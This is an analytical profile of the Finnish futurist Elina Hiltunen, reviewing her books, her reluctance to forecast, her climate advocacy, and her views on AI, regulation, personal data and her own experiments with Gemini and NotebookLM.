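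The studies offer some evidence, all of it from the method's inventors, that the method widens the range of ideas, but none that it improves preparedness. To test that, researchers would have to give two groups of officers the same problem and only one group the cards, then put both through an exercise with a surprise attack that neither had written about. If the officers with the cards recognised the attack sooner or responded better, that would be evidence that the method improves preparedness.

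## What do her books and public commentary say about technology and AI?

Hiltunen has written or co-written 15 books, including children's books and a volume of science fiction. In an interview for Aalto University, she counted about seven books about the future. Speaker profiles that credit her with 14 books list fewer about the future, with four on Gerd Leonhard's website and five on the A-Speakers website. The profiles may leave out her fiction, and they predate her newest book.

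Hiltunen calls her books her notes, and she finds and sorts new information by writing them. She simplifies them so that more people can read them, but she writes mainly for herself. This may be why most of her futures books survey a subject rather than defend a single thesis.

### From a travel guide to Romeo and Juliet

Hiltunen's *Matkaopas tulevaisuuteen* ("A Travel Guide to the Future", 2012) uses examples from Finnish and international companies to show how organisations apply foresight to strategy, innovation and communication. *Foresight and Innovation* (2013) looks like its English counterpart, since its subtitle is about how companies are coping with the future. Examples help readers who want to copy a method, but they are less useful for judging whether it improves results, because a company that uses foresight may do well for other reasons.

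In 2014 she published *Teknoelämää 2035* with Kari Hiltunen, who has a doctorate in chemical engineering and decades of experience in taking new technologies into mass production. The English edition, *Technolife 2035*, followed in May 2015. The book starts from the idea that whatever laboratories are developing today may reach the public in a few years, and in a more refined form in about ten, so current research is a good place to start looking for how people might live in 2035.

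The first part of the book covers the forces that drive technology or hold it back, and the people who forecast it. The second covers fields such as energy, transport, biotechnology, robotics and space. The third presents three possible worlds in 2035 through two characters, Romeo and Juliet. Because the couple is the same in each world, readers can see what the technology changes in their lives. The authors believe that relationships will still affect people more than anything else, but a love story can hardly test that belief, since its plot already centres on the relationship.

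The publisher quotes a favourable review by Vitali Vitaliev, who thought almost anyone could follow the book. The review appeared in Engineering & Technology, the magazine of the institution that had billed Hiltunen as its "in-house futurologist", so it is not entirely independent.

### What happened to graphene

In *Esityksen tiivistelmä* ("Summary of the Presentation"), a set of slides on the website of Finland's association of municipalities, Hiltunen maps some of the technologies in the 2014 book. Under materials, she lists 3D printing and graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Under space, she lists tourism, the settlement of Mars and the design of a space elevator, a cable that would carry loads from the ground into orbit.

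She looked back at two of these in 2022. She told The Futurists that she had been expecting graphene to boom ever since she wrote about its possibilities, but eight years later it had not. One of the hosts mentioned the difficulty of making it at scale. She thought the space elevator might be decades or even centuries away.

Graphene's slow progress shows a weakness in the book's starting point, though it does not count as a failed prediction because the book explored possibilities. A material can perform well in a laboratory for years before anyone finds a way to manufacture it cheaply, and the research alone won't reveal how long that will take. The book's optimism about timing is a little surprising, since Kari Hiltunen had worked on this stage of development.

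### Ten megatrends

After a book on consumer trends, Hiltunen wrote *Tulossa huomenna* ("Coming Tomorrow", 2019), which covers ten megatrends: climate change, population growth, changes in population structure, urbanisation, globalisation, growing wealth and consumption, growing inequality, pollution and dwindling resources, digitalisation, and the development of technology. The municipal slides and her newest book contain almost the same list, because megatrends change slowly. The list by itself is therefore of little use to a client. Beside it on the slide, she asks a more useful question, which is how these megatrends could affect the client's own industry.

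In *Huomisen maaseutu* ("Tomorrow's Countryside"), a review for a Finnish rural studies journal, Puupponen (2019) found the book interesting, up to date and convincing in its use of figures. The chapter on food was the most relevant to the countryside. In it, Hiltunen says flatly that eating meat and dairy products is not sustainable. She concedes that this will not please everyone and that people have reason to worry about jobs in the meat industry. She hopes lab-grown meat will solve part of the problem.

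Puupponen wanted a deeper analysis of what livestock farming means for rural life and more about the dairy industry's efforts to become carbon neutral. The criticism is fair because Hiltunen argues from global totals, which cannot show what a village loses when its last dairy farm closes.

The review also calls her quite optimistic about technology and places the book within ecological modernisation, a school of environmental thought that links technological progress with cultural change. One example that fits is the German consultancy Drees & Sommer, which she admires for choosing building materials so that everyone knows from the start how long they will last and where they will go next. The user of a building could then rent its materials instead of owning them. But she ends the book by saying technology will not be enough without cooperation, difficult political decisions and, above all,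 a change in how people think.

By 2022 she sounded less sure that growth and sustainability could go together. She asked The Futurists whether people could really buy green clothes, keep the economy growing and be sustainable, or whether the economy should shrink, and said she did not have the answer.

### Fiction and infographics

In 2021 Hiltunen published *Sinä päivänä 20X9* ("On That Day 20X9") through her own company, Saageli. It contains seven stories about the future, two of which are available in English. She told The Futurists that the storyteller in her latest science fiction book, presumably this one, was an artificial intelligence that ran on a quantum computer, read people's minds and influenced their dreams.

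Her 15th book is a picture book for adults, which she described to Aalto University without giving its title. She chose the format because people want information quickly and visually. It has about 250 pages of infographics on the ten megatrends and 35 pages of references. It probably came out in 2025, because the A-Speakers profile mentions a nomination that year but still gives her total as 14 books.

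Its facts come from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the UN's climate panel. She rules out social media comment sections and refrigerator magnets as sources, and says somebody once cited a magnet in a PhD thesis.

### Columns, television and interviews

According to A-Speakers, Hiltunen has written for the business publications Talouselämä and Taloussanomat, the retail cooperative magazine Yhteishyvä and Finnair's in-flight magazine Blue Wings. She now writes for the computer magazine Mikrobitti, and her column there began in 2017, according to Champions Speakers. She has also appeared on *Prisma Studio*, a science series from the public broadcaster Yle.

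Her longer interviews show her views better than these lists do. In *Opening your mind for a different kind of future with Elina Hilunten*, Hellyer spoke to her about technology and her move into science fiction. They probably spoke around 2021, when she had 12 books out and two more on the way. The Futurists released their interview with her on 30 September 2022.

The most recent is the Aalto interview, which the university published on 28 January 2026 in a series for the 30th anniversary of IDBM. It was most likely recorded in the last months of 2025, because Hiltunen had just defended her second thesis and one of the weak signals she mentioned was a bright yellow page on Yle's text television, intended as a light for the dark season.

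### Why she won't forecast

The introduction to *Technolife 2035* quotes an old saying that anyone who predicts the future is lying, even when right. Hiltunen has kept to that view. Asked on The Futurists for the best forecast a futurist had ever made, she answered that a good futurist doesn't make any, although the show advertised the episode with "her more concerning forecasts on potential climate collapse".

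Hiltunen argues that forecasts can be dangerous, but she also joked to Aalto that saying the future is unpredictable is how futurists "save our backs". The joke is partly true. When the podcast's host, Irina Viippola, asked whether she had seen Donald Trump's second term coming, Hiltunen replied that she could not predict, but that she had a good scenario without Trump in power and a bad one with him. These scenarios might help someone prepare, but because they cover every outcome, no election result could have shown that they were poor.

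She is also less strict about forecasting than she sounds. In the same interview she said that the East is "definitely going to be" the centre of global power, which is a forecast in the ordinary sense. Even if she meant to describe a megatrend, megatrends can slow down or reverse, and her own paper on sanctions criticises trend analysis for missing such breaks. She was more careful about population, giving the UN's estimate of 10.2 billion people in 2100 and explaining that it was the middle one of several scenarios.

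### Climate first

Hiltunen opens her talks with climate change and biodiversity loss because she considers them the biggest threats to humankind. She told The Futurists that the planet would survive without people, but people would not survive without the planet. She answered "science" when the hosts asked how she could be certain that these were the issues that mattered.

Hiltunen opened a talk on logistics with global warming and the loss of species. Scientists can show that both are happening and what harm they do, but putting them first was a judgement about priorities, and she did not compare them with other dangers. She did explain why they matter to armed forces, which may have to deal with flooded coastal cities, large numbers of refugees and wars over fresh water.

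She also has a personal reason. In her childhood, southern Finland had snow from November to March. Now it comes only in January and February, and the rest of the winter is dark because there is hardly any sun and no snow to brighten the ground.

She proposes conventional remedies, such as replacing fossil fuels and planting trees. She rejects climate engineering, such as adding sulphur compounds to aircraft fuel, because nobody can know what it would do. She finds hope in the Montreal agreement on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which shows that governments can act together. When the hosts asked how the world would cope with hundreds of millions of climate refugees, her only answer was to limit the warming now.

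In these passages Hiltunen openly campaigns as well as describing possible futures. She tells companies that they share the responsibility, and she "won't shut up" about it. At the end of the Aalto interview, she called for more discussion of what is right for other people, animals and the environment, and less concern with profit.

### AI: a bubble around something real

AI seems to have become more prominent in Hiltunen's books. The publisher's list of fields in *Technolife 2035* includes computing and robotics but not AI, though the book may cover AI under either heading. In 2019 Puupponen named AI as one of the subjects of *Tulossa huomenna*, and Hiltunen's newest book has a timeline of AI's development.

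Hiltunen told Aalto University that the world was living in an AI hype or bubble. She based this on AI's history since the 1950s, in which "summers" of enthusiasm and investment have been followed by "winters". She did not discuss company valuations or say what might end the current summer. Still, she called progress since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 amazing, and pointed out that people had already been using AI for years in spam filters and online recommendations. She expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, to come next and change how people work.

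AI tools have already changed Hiltunen's own work a great deal, and she is sure they will replace some jobs. She advises office workers and experts to learn them, because people who use AI will compete for jobs with people who don't, and she thinks the AI users will obviously win. This is sensible advice for an individual, but it doesn't address how many jobs will be left, and nobody in an office has an advantage once everyone there has learned the same tools. She also said that people will still be needed, but gave no reason.

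She also warned, "don't outsource your thinking to artificial intelligence". She did not explain this directly, but went on to list problems with the technology. A model is only as good as its training material, which may contain biases, and nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. AI also uses energy and water, and the equipment adds to electronic waste. She gave no figures for these problems, which is unusual for her.

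Her remarks about writing suggest a better reason for the warning. If writing books is how she learns, she would learn much less by having a machine write them.

### Her trials of Gemini and NotebookLM

Hiltunen has nevertheless let AI do some of her writing. For her research on future wars, she gave Google's AI model Gemini seven cards her tool had drawn at random and asked it for a story. She then put the story into NotebookLM, a Google program that works from documents the user supplies, and asked for a video, which was ready within minutes.

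In another trial, she gave NotebookLM a one-page column she had written about turning cars into weapons. The program produced a 12-minute podcast in Finnish, in which a male and a female voice discussed the column. She was most surprised that the voices used the filler words people use while they think. If AI could do that, she asked, "where do we need the humans?"

The hesitations show how well the program imitates conversation, since it does not need to pause mid-recording to think. Hiltunen did not say whether the discussion was accurate or what the program had added to turn one page into a 12-minute recording.

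The war stories raise a different problem, because if Gemini works out why an unlikely enemy would attack an unlikely target, officers don't practise doing so themselves. Hiltunen could answer that officers can read and criticise many more stories this way, which may be worth more if the aim is variety. She did not say whether she had compared the two ways of using the cards.

The trials also support her view that machines can be creative. She disagrees with people who think only humans can be. She defines creativity as combining two things that nobody has combined before, and she sees no reason why a machine could not do that. Her argument is sound by this definition, but the definition is very broad. Her card tool also makes new combinations, and few people would call a random draw creative. Most would also expect a creative person to notice which combinations are worth keeping. A machine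 may be able to do that too, but the trials she described don't show whether it can, because she chose the task and judged the results herself.

AI can already make music, pictures and videos, and Hiltunen said she would be lying if she claimed that creative businesses would escape its effects.

### Regulation, data and control

Hiltunen thinks now is the time for laws and limits on AI, because in the future it will be able to do some things that people do not want. She finds it funny that people criticise the European Union for being slow and making rules while the United States and China race ahead. She did not name a law or say which uses of AI to forbid.

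She was more specific about personal data, and wants rules on what information about Europeans others may use. She gave her own smartwatch as an example. She argues that people already leave an enormous digital footprint, that watches add data about their bodies, and that whoever holds all this can better predict what people will do and how they think. She finds that frightening in the hands of big companies, and asked what a dictatorship would do with it. She didn't mention evidence that anyone can yet predict thoughts from such data, but her concern doesn't depend on perfect predictions, since a government could arrest people based on inaccurate ones.

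Her fiction takes the same fear further with a mind-reading computer. She told The Futurists that she hoped such an entity would be kind to people. This is the closest she comes in these interviews to discussing alignment, or whether an AI system will pursue the goals people intend. Her hope was about a fictional character, and she did not say how anyone could make a real system kind or how likely an unkind one would be.

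In the Aalto interview, she mentioned dystopian scenarios in which AI leads humanity in different directions, and said that people should consider them to avoid them. She did not describe any of these scenarios or say that people might lose control of AI. When Viippola said that people can't leave moral discussion to AI, Hiltunen agreed, saying "definitely not". The Futurists opened their episode with a survey in which about 36% of AI researchers thought that AI decisions could lead to catastrophe, but the hosts never asked Hiltunen whether she agreed.
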